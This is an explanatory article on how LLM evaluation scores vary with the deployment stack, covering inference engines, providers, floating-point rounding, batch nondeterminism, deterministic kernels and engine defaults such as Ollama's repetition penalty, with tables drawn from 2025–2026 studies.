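# Evaluating AI models across the software and hardware stacks they will be deployed on

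## What a deployment stack is and why a score depends on it

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Answering a question also requires a program to load the weights, chips to do the arithmetic, and somebody to choose many settings, from the number format of the calculation to the longest answer the service will return. The deployment stack is everything between the weights and the user: hardware, numerical code, inference engine (the software that loads the model and generates its output), settings, service limits and safeguards. A configuration fully specifies every layer of that stack.

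Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every benchmark is run in a particular configuration, and the score applies to the model in that configuration, but people quote it as the model's own. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) observe in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* that researchers almost never disclose the name and version of their inference software, because they assume it makes no difference. They describe a score as a joint property of the model, the prompt, the test program and possibly the computing environment. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the more general problem that it can be hard to know whether a result reflects the model or the method of testing it.

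In *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018) described image-recognition software as a stack of layers, from the application through frameworks and libraries down to the chip, and warned that an error could start in any of them. In one example, two libraries decode the same photograph with the colour channels in opposite orders (red-green-blue and blue-green-red). A network that receives the wrong order is liable to misclassify objects that people recognise by colour, such as lemons, even though its weights are unchanged and no error message appears. Dakkak and colleagues also pointed out that containers, the packaged software environments that many engineers trust to make a run repeatable, cannot keep hardware settings constant.

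### How a model turns text into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary, the logit, and a higher logit marks a likelier continuation. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

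Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the engine sets. The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities. The program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so engines take the token with the highest logit instead, a rule called greedy decoding.

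Greedy decoding can give different answers on different stacks, because a small numerical difference can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.99. At $T=1$ the odds between them are about 50.25 to 49.75, but greedy decoding always picks the first. If some layer of the stack raises the second logit by 0.02, greedy decoding picks the second instead. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) explain in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that a single early flip can lead to a completely different answer, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

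The context window is the largest number of tokens, counting both prompt and answer, that a model or a service can handle at once. A batch is a group of requests that an engine processes together to keep the chips busy. Users of a shared service do not choose which requests are batched with theirs. A model has open weights if its developer has published them, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. If the weights are closed, outsiders can only send requests to machines that the developer or its partners control.

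### One question on its way down and back

An evaluator might send one question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, over the internet to an open-weight model. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, describes most of the steps the question goes through.

The stack begins with the harness, the program that presents test tasks to a model, passes on its tool calls and manages its context. The harness puts each question into a prompt and attaches settings such as temperature. Epoch AI found that four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond used four different prompts, with default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

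The request may then pass through a router, which forwards it to one of several providers, companies that host the model. The provider can change between requests, and settings can get lost on the way. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from the router OpenRouter, so all three effort levels performed alike.

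Next comes the provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests. Providers cap the length of answers and the rate of requests, and the caps differ. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and some providers allow fewer. The form of the API can matter too: the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, between its own API implementation and the common OpenAI-style one. (A percentage point is the plain difference between two percentages. A rise from 50% to 55% is five points, though it is also a 10% increase.)

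Safeguards are the classifiers, filters and instructions that a deployment adds around the model. They can block or alter a request before it reaches the model. If the request isn't blocked, it goes into the chat template, a text pattern that marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins. The model learned a particular pattern in training, and an outdated template gives it a different one. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, and engines with their own tokenizer code may split the same text differently.

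The inference engine, for example vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, then puts the request into a batch. It may reuse stored calculations from earlier requests, and it supplies its own default for any setting the user left blank. It does the arithmetic by calling kernels, small programs that multiply and add large tables of numbers on the chip. Kernels differ in the order in which they add numbers and in their precision, which is the number format (FP32, BF16, FP8) they use for weights and calculations. Computers round as they calculate, so a different order can change the last digits. The provider may also have quantized the model, which means storing or computing it in fewer bits to save memory and time. The chips are the bottom layer of the stack, and a different chip often needs a different kernel. How an operator splits one model across several chips also has a measurable effect, though Epoch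 AI calls it small.

After the model computes logits, the sampling code turns them into tokens. Besides temperature, it may apply top-p or top-k, which discard unlikely tokens, or a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Safeguards may then inspect the finished answer. Finally, an output parser in the harness searches the text for a letter from A to D. If its pattern doesn't match the format of a correct answer, the harness marks that answer wrong.

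Even a plain configuration takes many details to describe in full. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, served eight open-weight models with vLLM in BF16, without quantization, on four NVIDIA H200 chips, with greedy decoding, a default limit of 1,024 output tokens and a stated context limit for each model. For the hosted models, it turned off the provider's content filters, which would otherwise have blocked some requests merely for mentioning hacking. That makes sense for measuring knowledge, but users with the filters on get a different service.

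### The model, the endpoint and the system

A name such as "DeepSeek-V3.2" can refer to several different objects. The model is the trained network itself. An endpoint is one hosted instance of a model that users reach through an API, a definition close to the one in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, and one model may have dozens. The whole system is the endpoint together with the harness, tools and safeguards around it, which is what a user of a finished product deals with. (Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses "system" more narrowly, for a dedicated computing environment such as a rented virtual machine.)

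Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, go further and write the hosted service as a tuple:

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

The letters stand for the model variant, the provider, the protocol (how the API behaves), the effective context limit, the price, the distribution of speed and delay, the reliability, and the time of measurement. The time matters because a provider can replace the engine or chips without changing the endpoint's name, so a test from March describes the endpoint as it was in March. Li and colleagues also insist that claims about a checkpoint, meaning one exact set of released weights, need evidence about those weights. A matching name in a provider's catalogue is weaker evidence.

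### How much an evaluator can see and fix

Pape and colleagues surveyed the inference software available as of January 2026. They found 200 products that support open-weight or local models, have a public repository or API, and show signs of use (at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a live API). They sorted these products by how much control the user has.

| Class | Number | Examples | What the evaluator can fix | What can stay hidden or change |
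|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted library | 121 | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | Weights file, precision, engine version, chat template, settings, chips | Little, though some internal optimizations are impractical to switch off |
| Managed platform | 51 | Fireworks AI, Together AI | Model name and the settings that the API accepts | Engine, model revision, batching, chips |
| Router | 28 | OpenRouter, LiteLLM | Request settings and, where the router allows it, the provider | Everything the provider hides, plus translated settings, retries and fallbacks |

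The headline number slightly overstates the variety of engines. Pape and colleagues define an engine as standalone software that loads a model and generates text, whereas a router passes requests along without loading a model. A managed platform does run an engine, but the customer may have no way to learn which one. Of the 121 libraries, 43 had received no changes to their main code for six months, which will probably make it harder to repeat old tests on them.

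The survey does not cover APIs that offer only closed models. For an evaluator, these APIs resemble managed platforms, except that nobody outside can download the weights and run them elsewhere as a check. Evaluation software has to support all of these routes. The *Model Providers* page for Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, groups them into APIs from the AI laboratories, cloud APIs, hosted open models and local open models.

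Fixing the provider removes some of the uncertainty that a router introduces. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used OpenRouter to reach two open-weight models, named a fixed provider in every request and disabled fallbacks to others. A check of the provider tags on 200 runs found none that mixed providers. Each model's runs were split between two providers (Baidu and Novita for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba and Novita for Qwen3.8-27B), so the paper describes its results as those of a model served through a fixed mixture of providers. Fixing the provider does not reveal which engine, precision or chips it uses.

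Self-hosting gives evaluators the most control, but it also makes them responsible for any mistakes in the setup. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), from an international network of government evaluation bodies, treats degraded serving as a particular risk of self-hosting. A bad quantization, an engine bug or a wrong chat template can lower scores without any visible sign in the averages. The paper advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps.

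### Random variation, systematic shifts and faults

Two runs of the same model may give different scores because of random variation, the differences that remain when an evaluator repeats a test in the same configuration. Most of this variation usually comes from sampling at a temperature above zero, but NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because the provider's batches change. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single implementation vary by about as much, so chance alone could explain that range.

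A confidence interval puts a size on this kind of doubt. Evaluators usually compute it so that, over many repetitions of the whole exercise, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a share $p$ of correct answers on $n$ questions, the usual approximation is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 77% correct on 198 questions, the formula gives a range of about 71% to 83%, which includes all of Epoch AI's averages. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many questions. The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, so rerunning the same 198 does not remove the uncertainty that comes from which questions were drawn. NIST, the US standards institute, warned when announcing its publication AI 800-3 that common ways of reporting benchmarks fail to quantify uncertainty accurately or mix up different notions of performance.

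A systematic shift is a difference between configurations that persists however often the evaluator repeats the test. Pape and colleagues held weights, hardware and decoding settings constant and found that changing the engine alone could move a score by up to 16.6 points. Averaging over more runs measures such a difference more precisely but does not reduce it. Masoudian and colleagues attribute roughly 39% of the variability a user sees when running several frameworks with their default settings to the framework itself, and the rest to sampling noise and mismatched defaults. Mismatched defaults also recur on every run, so the systematic share must be higher than 39%. Their three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights) and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the proportion may well differ for large models in data centres.

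A fault is a departure from what the operator meant to provide, such as an answer that stops halfway, a rate-limit error that the harness scores as a wrong answer, or a reasoning setting that never reaches the model. Faults and deliberate shifts can look identical to a customer, who sees a lower score in either case. Artificial Analysis (2026), announcing an index of endpoint accuracy, notes that providers quantize weights and tune their software to gain speed and cut costs, and that they sometimes ship bugs. The distinction matters because the provider will want to fix a bug but may be content with a trade-off.

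Whether a fault should count against the score depends on the purpose of the test. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong, because a customer would also have received no answer. For its public benchmark tables, it normally clears errors before reporting results, because those tables are meant to measure the model.

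The choice of configuration also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. NAAIMES advises evaluators to match the conditions of actual use where practical, but it also describes evaluations meant to find the upper limit of a model's ability, which may require settings that few users have. Actual use also involves more than one configuration. In the API traffic that Li and colleagues sampled in the last quarter of 2025, the older DeepSeek-V3 and R1 models still received the most requests after newer versions had come out. An evaluator with the budget for one thorough test could run it on the oldest deployment still in service, the newest, or the one closest to what most users get, and the three might produce different scores.

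## How rounding differences between chips and batches change answers

Two deployments with the same weights, prompt and settings can still give different answers, because computers do arithmetic with rounded numbers. BF16, a common format for running language models, keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers lie 2 apart, so the format has no 257. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties sends it to 256. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

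$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 256 + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 256$$

$$256 + (1 + 1) \;\rightarrow\; 256 + 2 \;\rightarrow\; 258$$

A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single internal value. The chip splits the products into groups, sums each group in parallel and then combines the subtotals. Another chip or kernel can split the products differently, and the resulting differences in the model's internal values are called numerical drift.

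*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) examined the machine instructions of the main kernels on an NVIDIA A100 chip and found that most of them do their internal arithmetic in FP32, even when the inputs are in BF16. They round to BF16 when they store the result for the next kernel. In FP32, both orders in the example above give 258. But FP32 also rounds, though much more finely, so different orders can still give sums that differ in their last digits. Occasionally, two such sums fall on opposite sides of a BF16 rounding boundary. For example, 256.99997 is stored as 256 and 257.00003 as 258, so a difference of 0.00006 becomes a difference of 2.

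Zhu and colleagues conclude that machines disagree because of rounding when results are stored, rather than the arithmetic inside the kernels, which seems slightly too strong. The same number always rounds to the same result, so two machines can only disagree if something else differs first, and that is the order of addition. They measured error relative to a full FP32 calculation, and storage rounding clearly causes most of that error. In one experiment they ran models in FP32 but cut the stored results to a chosen number of binary digits. The more digits they kept, the fewer answers changed, and the answers became stable well before the full 23.

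The errors then pass from layer to layer. Zhu and colleagues found that they grow roughly exponentially with depth. Pape and colleagues compared engines at every layer boundary and found that no single layer was responsible for the errors.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 12.51 and 12.53. Greedy decoding should choose the second token, but BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so both logits round to 12.5 and the software's tie-breaking rule decides. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. If drift in an earlier layer raises the second logit from 12.53 to 12.54, it rounds to 12.5625 and the second token is chosen without a tie. FP16 would have kept the original two logits apart, at about 12.508 and 12.531.

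*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper later presented at NeurIPS, reports an example in which two BF16 runs of the same question diverged. At the point of divergence, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio of the first two probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. So if the logits lay in that range, a single rounding step was the difference between the clear lead in the first run and the near tie in the second.

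From there the two answers develop separately, though they may still reach the same conclusion by different routes. If each token had an independent chance $q$ of flipping, the chance of at least one flip in an answer of $n$ tokens would be

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, an answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of diverging, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 63%. In practice the risk varies from token to token, because a token can flip only when its top two candidates have nearly equal probabilities. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, produce many more tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two candidates are often nearly tied.

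### What changes the order of calculation

A kernel written for a different GPU may split the sums differently. The number of GPUs also matters because under tensor parallelism, which divides a model among several GPUs, each GPU adds up its own share before they combine the subtotals. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the leading token varied before any answers diverged. It varied more with four GPUs than with two, slightly more on A100 chips than on L40S chips, and, unexpectedly to them, more with small batches than with large ones. They conjecture that small batches involve more sequential steps in which errors build up.

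Batch size is the hardest of these factors for an outside evaluator to control. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that answers vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. The same applies to services that run on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Even if a kernel repeats its result exactly for the same batch, a user can get a different answer when the batch is different. The company disputed the common explanation that answers vary mainly because parallel threads on a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, since a typical pass through a language model usually contains no such operation.

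The effect is easy to produce. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the blogger Zhu (2025) summarises a company's test in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs with ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar tests by the developers of the SGLang engine, using Qwen3-8B and 50 trials per test. One prompt produced three or four different outputs as the batch size varied. A harder test, which randomly batched prompts cut from the same long text, produced as many as 18.

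Engines also save time in ways that alter the calculation. Prefix caching stores the work done on the beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse it. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces and adds numbers in a different order. CUDA graphs record a series of kernel launches and replay it as a single launch. Replaying shouldn't change any numbers, but switching the feature off may change which kernels the engine uses.

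Even the last step, picking the highest logit, can give different results. Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy, one of the engines they tested, searches for the highest logit in parallel, and when two are equal, its choice depends on which thread finishes first. The old explanation that thread timing changes answers is therefore correct in some cases.

### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues used vLLM to run four open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are ordinary chat models, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are reasoning models. Each model took AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three levels of the programming test LiveCodeBench. They used greedy decoding and tested 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three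 batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran all 12 configurations in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
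| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

FP32 removes nearly all of the variation. FP16 usually helps, with two exceptions in the table. The largest figure, which the paper's abstract describes as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been wider. It also comes from a test of only 30 problems, where each answer changes the score by 3.3 points. If a model tossed a fair coin on every problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On MATH500, the same model in BF16 varied by about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the diverging answers must have stayed right or stayed wrong.

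Answer length varied more. On AIME'24 in BF16, the number of tokens in a typical answer had a standard deviation across configurations of about 9,200 for the distilled Qwen model and 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This difference is partly due to the output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. Still, a reported drop of a few thousand tokens in the length of a model's reasoning could be due to a different GPU.

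Averaging over many sampled answers removes much of the problem. At a temperature of 0.7 in BF16, the distilled Qwen model's average score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this spread to limited precision. But sampling noise alone could produce up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64, so the numerical differences add no visible shift. With 64 runs, the spread was larger in FP32 (0.7) than in BF16. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated sampling with error bars when resources allow, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

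Pape and colleagues got a compatible result by switching off individual optimizations. They tested on one NVIDIA H100 chip with FP16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one. The table shows how many points each change raised or lowered the GPQA-Diamond score, where one question is worth about 0.51 points.

| Change | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
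| Prefix caching off | llama.cpp | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Prefix caching off | Ollama | +1.01 | +3.54 | −1.01 |
| Prefix caching off | SGLang | +0.51 | −0.50 | +1.01 |
| Prefix caching off | vLLM | 0.00 | +0.50 | +0.04 |
| CUDA graphs off | SGLang | +1.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CUDA graphs off | vLLM | −0.51 | −1.52 | +1.05 |
| Ties go to lowest token number | LMDeploy | 0.00 | −3.54 | −0.50 |

Eight of the 21 entries are gains, nine are losses and four are zero. The biggest change, 3.54 points, amounts to seven questions. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, none of these changes moved a score by much more than one point. Where the table shows zero, some answers still changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

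In two further experiments, raising the batch size from one to four moved GSM8K scores by roughly half a point at most, and replacing the H100 with an NVIDIA L40 moved each engine's score by less than one point. Ordinary rounding mostly changes which questions a model gets right rather than how many. The gaps of up to 16.6 points between engines that Pape and colleagues report come largely from settings, which shift scores in a consistent direction. A fault in the numerical code, such as a compiler fault that affected Google's TPU chips, can also make answers consistently worse.

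### Reproducibility, agreement and accuracy

Zhu and colleagues distinguish three properties. Reproducibility across hardware means the same model and input give the same final answer on different chips. Agreement with FP32 means a run gives the same answer as a reference run in FP32 on an H100. Accuracy means the answer is correct.

The paper's main experiment measured how often models' final answers matched a reference. Five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on an NVIDIA A100, an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300X. An answer counted as flipped if it differed from the reference, including if it broke off or could not be parsed. Averaged over the three chips, between 8.0% and 16.5% of answers flipped in BF16, depending on the model, and between 3.8% and 6.0% in FP16.

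These figures do not measure how often an A100 disagrees with an MI300X, because two BF16 deployments could depart from the FP32 reference on the same questions in the same way and agree with each other perfectly. A low flip rate is more informative because it limits how often two deployments can disagree. If each differs from the reference on 0.1% of questions, they can differ from each other on at most 0.2%.

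Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with 4-bit quantized weights on 1,273 medical examination questions, once with 16-bit calculation and once in FP32. The final answer differed on 185 questions (14.5%), but accuracy was 72.43% both times. The FP32 run was slightly less accurate in some other comparisons, so it serves as a stable point of comparison and not as the model at its best.

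Zhu and colleagues found that many of the flips at relatively high precision came from questions on which the model was uncertain between options. They suggest measuring reproducibility on questions the model answers confidently. This advice has a drawback for capability evaluations, because evaluators deliberately choose questions near the limit of what a model can do.

### Remedies and what they cost

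The most direct remedy is to calculate in FP32. Yuan and colleagues say that this doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16, and they offer an alternative called LayerCast that uses 34% less memory than full FP32. LayerCast stores the weights in BF16, converts them to FP32 one layer at a time just before they are needed, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. If the developer released the model in BF16, storing the weights this way loses no precision. With LayerCast, less than 3.4% of answers diverged across configurations.

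Zhu and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown on a heavily loaded server, where FP32 with LayerCast took between 4.2 and 13.1 times as long per token as BF16. The H100 has special circuits that multiply BF16 numbers 14.8 times as fast as its ordinary circuits multiply FP32 numbers, and FP32 cannot use them. A lightly loaded server probably spends more of its time moving weights from memory, which would bring the slowdown closer to the doubling that Yuan and colleagues describe. On recent GPUs, the attention kernel that Zhu and colleagues used falls back to TF32, a format with only 10 binary digits after the leading 1, unless the user explicitly forbids it. An evaluator who has selected FP32 may therefore not be getting it everywhere.

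Batch-invariant kernels add a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests share its batch, without changing the precision. Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels for matrix multiplication, normalization and attention, and in its test they reduced the 80 different outputs to one. SGLang built a deterministic mode on them.

Other parts of the engine also split up the work, and the split can depend on which requests are processed together. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts and an engine that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally the engine would take the whole first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt would determine where the second is cut. The deterministic mode cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, so it takes the first 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the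 next round. At temperatures above zero, the mode derives its random numbers from a seed that the user supplies, so the same request and seed always give the same sample.

In LMSYS's tests, the deterministic mode gave exactly one output in every case. Running times rose by 34% on average with the two faster attention kernels and by 45% to 55% with a third. LMSYS compares its 34% with a 61.5% slowdown that Thinking Machines Lab had reported, but the two figures come from different tests. When LMSYS described the mode in September 2025, it worked on one or two GPUs but not reliably on more. With two GPUs there are only two subtotals to add, so their order makes no difference. The mode also did not support mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which send each token through only part of the network. Researchers have since proposed methods that keep the order fixed for different numbers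 of GPUs, and Zhu and colleagues also mention LLM-42, a system that generates tokens speculatively and then verifies them.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, HEAL, accepts small differences but tries to keep them too small to change an answer. It works in three steps:

1. It keeps the main values that pass from layer to layer in FP32, and it uses FP16 instead of BF16 for the inputs to matrix multiplication.
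2. It stores the values that attention works with as 16-bit whole numbers with a scaling factor. They take up the same space as 16-bit floating-point numbers but waste fewer digits.
3. It splits each high-precision input to a matrix multiplication into a main part and a small remainder, both in FP16, multiplies each by the weights on the fast 16-bit circuits, and adds the results.

For an input $h$ and weights $W$, the third step is

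$$hW^T \approx h_{\text{hi}}W^T + \frac{h_{\text{lo}}}{2^{10}}W^T$$

The first step alone provides most of the benefit. The table gives averages over five models and three chips, with running time per token relative to BF16.

| Method | Answers that differ from the FP32 reference | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 11.5% | 1.0 |
| TF32 with LayerCast | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| FP32 with LayerCast | 0.03% or less | 8.9 |
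| HEAL, first step only | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| HEAL, first two steps | 1.0% | 1.3 |
| HEAL, complete | 0.07% | 2.1 |

By the argument above, a flip rate of 0.07% means that any two of the chips disagree on at most about 0.14% of questions on average. Zhu and colleagues ran each model on a single GPU, so it is not yet known how well HEAL works when a large model is spread over many GPUs. Yuan and colleagues likewise tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

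### Two repeatable deployments can still disagree

A deterministic mode guarantees that a stack will repeat its own answers, but not that those answers will match another stack's. Two chips with different instructions may each add numbers in a fixed order, but not the same order. Zhu and colleagues point out that batch-invariant kernels fail across different kinds of GPU for this reason.

Pape and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GSM8K with 12 different seeds, using the Hugging Face transformers library with a batch size of one and no deterministic mode. The score was 78.47% every time on an H100 and 78.01% every time on an L40, a net difference of six questions. Repeating the test on one chip would not have revealed the different score on the other.

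Perfect repeatability can also hide uncertainty. If a model is nearly evenly split between answers to a question, a deterministic stack with greedy decoding produces the same answer on every run. The score doesn't vary between runs, but it still depends on how that stack happened to resolve the near-ties. Sampling with many different seeds gives a better idea of how the model tends to perform.

Determinism is more useful for finding the cause of a change. When the same stack always gives the same output, a different output means that somebody has changed something, and an engineer can rule out chance. An evaluator can also regenerate an exact transcript, such as one in which a model did something dangerous, provided that the original stack is still available. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower. Most users will therefore be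 on faster configurations whose outputs can vary between runs. To check whether those configurations behave like the tested one, an evaluator has to compare distributions of answers instead of looking for identical text.

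## How inference engines alter prompts and decoding

Inference engines round differently, and they can also change the prompt before it reaches the model or the rule that picks each token afterwards. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference, the Hugging Face transformers library. The engines were vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, which is popular for running models on personal computers.

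The researchers ran three standard models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B) and two reasoning models (DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B) on a single H100, in FP16, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one. The standard models could write up to 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models up to 32,768. To stop the engines from formatting prompts differently, the researchers filled in each model's chat template themselves and sent the finished text. They repeated every test with 12 random seeds and averaged the scores.

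The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the mathematics test GSM8K and the science test GPQA-Diamond. The last column is the gap between the highest and lowest score in the row.

| Model and test | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 90.83 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 | 90.45 | 90.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.23 | 84.15 | 84.53 | 74.30 | 84.23 | 83.85 | 10.24 |
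| Qwen3 30B, GSM8K | 91.74 | 91.74 | 91.79 | 91.81 | 91.74 | 91.72 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B, GSM8K | 78.47 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 61.87 | 78.24 | 78.32 | 16.60 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B, GSM8K | 94.39 | 94.24 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 94.31 | 94.16 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 35.86 | 38.89 | 35.35 | 37.88 | 34.85 | 34.81 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 24.75 | 23.74 | 25.76 | 22.22 | 23.23 | 25.76 | 3.54 |
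| Qwen3 30B, GPQA | 45.45 | 42.42 | 40.40 | 45.45 | 41.41 | 40.15 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B, GPQA | 33.33 | 31.82 | 35.86 | 27.27 | 31.31 | 33.84 | 8.59 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B, GPQA | 71.72 | 70.71 | 69.70 | 72.22 | 72.73 | 69.28 | 3.45 |

On the other two benchmarks, the gaps ranged from 2.57 to 5.71 points for LiveCodeBench (programming) and from 0.38 to 1.37 points for SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). The LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a set of 175 problems, so its widest gap would be ten problems.

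The 16.6-point gap is unusual. Three of the five models stayed within 0.4 points on GSM8K across engines, and the large gaps for the other two both come from low scores on Ollama. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because Ollama shares much of its numerical code with llama.cpp, which scored within a quarter of a point of the reference on both of those models.

More answers changed than the scores suggest. Pape and colleagues define the disagreement rate as the share of questions on which an engine's final answer $y$ differs from the reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, whether or not either is correct:

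$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}(y \neq y_{\text{ref}})$$

For the distilled DeepSeek model on Ollama, the answers to 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions (27.37%) changed, and the number of correct answers fell by 219, from 1,035 to 816. If $b$ questions went from wrong to right, $b + 219$ must have gone from right to wrong, and the two groups together cannot exceed 361. So at most 71 answers improved, while between 219 and 290 got worse. Rounding alone would have made the numbers of improved and worsened answers more similar.

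### An extra token and a repetition penalty

Pape and colleagues traced the low scores to two engine defaults. One was adding a beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that for many models should appear once at the start of a text. Ollama added this token even with its "raw" option, which is supposed to pass a prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy added it only for DeepSeek R1. The templates of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 already contain the token, so these models presumably received it twice. Qwen3 4B's template does not contain it, and the problem did not arise with that model.

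The other default is a repetition penalty of 1.1 in Ollama. In the common form of this rule, the engine changes the logit $z$ of every token that has recently appeared:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/1.1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 1.1\,z & \text{if } z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Both cases make the token less likely. The rule is meant to stop a model from looping, but a model has to repeat numbers in a mathematical argument. Suppose it has just calculated 36 and needs to write it again. The logit for "36" is 20, and the best alternative, which has not appeared yet, has a logit of 19. The penalty cuts 20 to about 18.2, so greedy decoding picks the wrong number.

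Removing each default separately gave the following scores.

| Change | Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, extra token removed | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 82.64 | 22.22 | 26.77 |
| Ollama, extra token removed | DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 61.87 | 69.22 | 27.27 | 29.29 |
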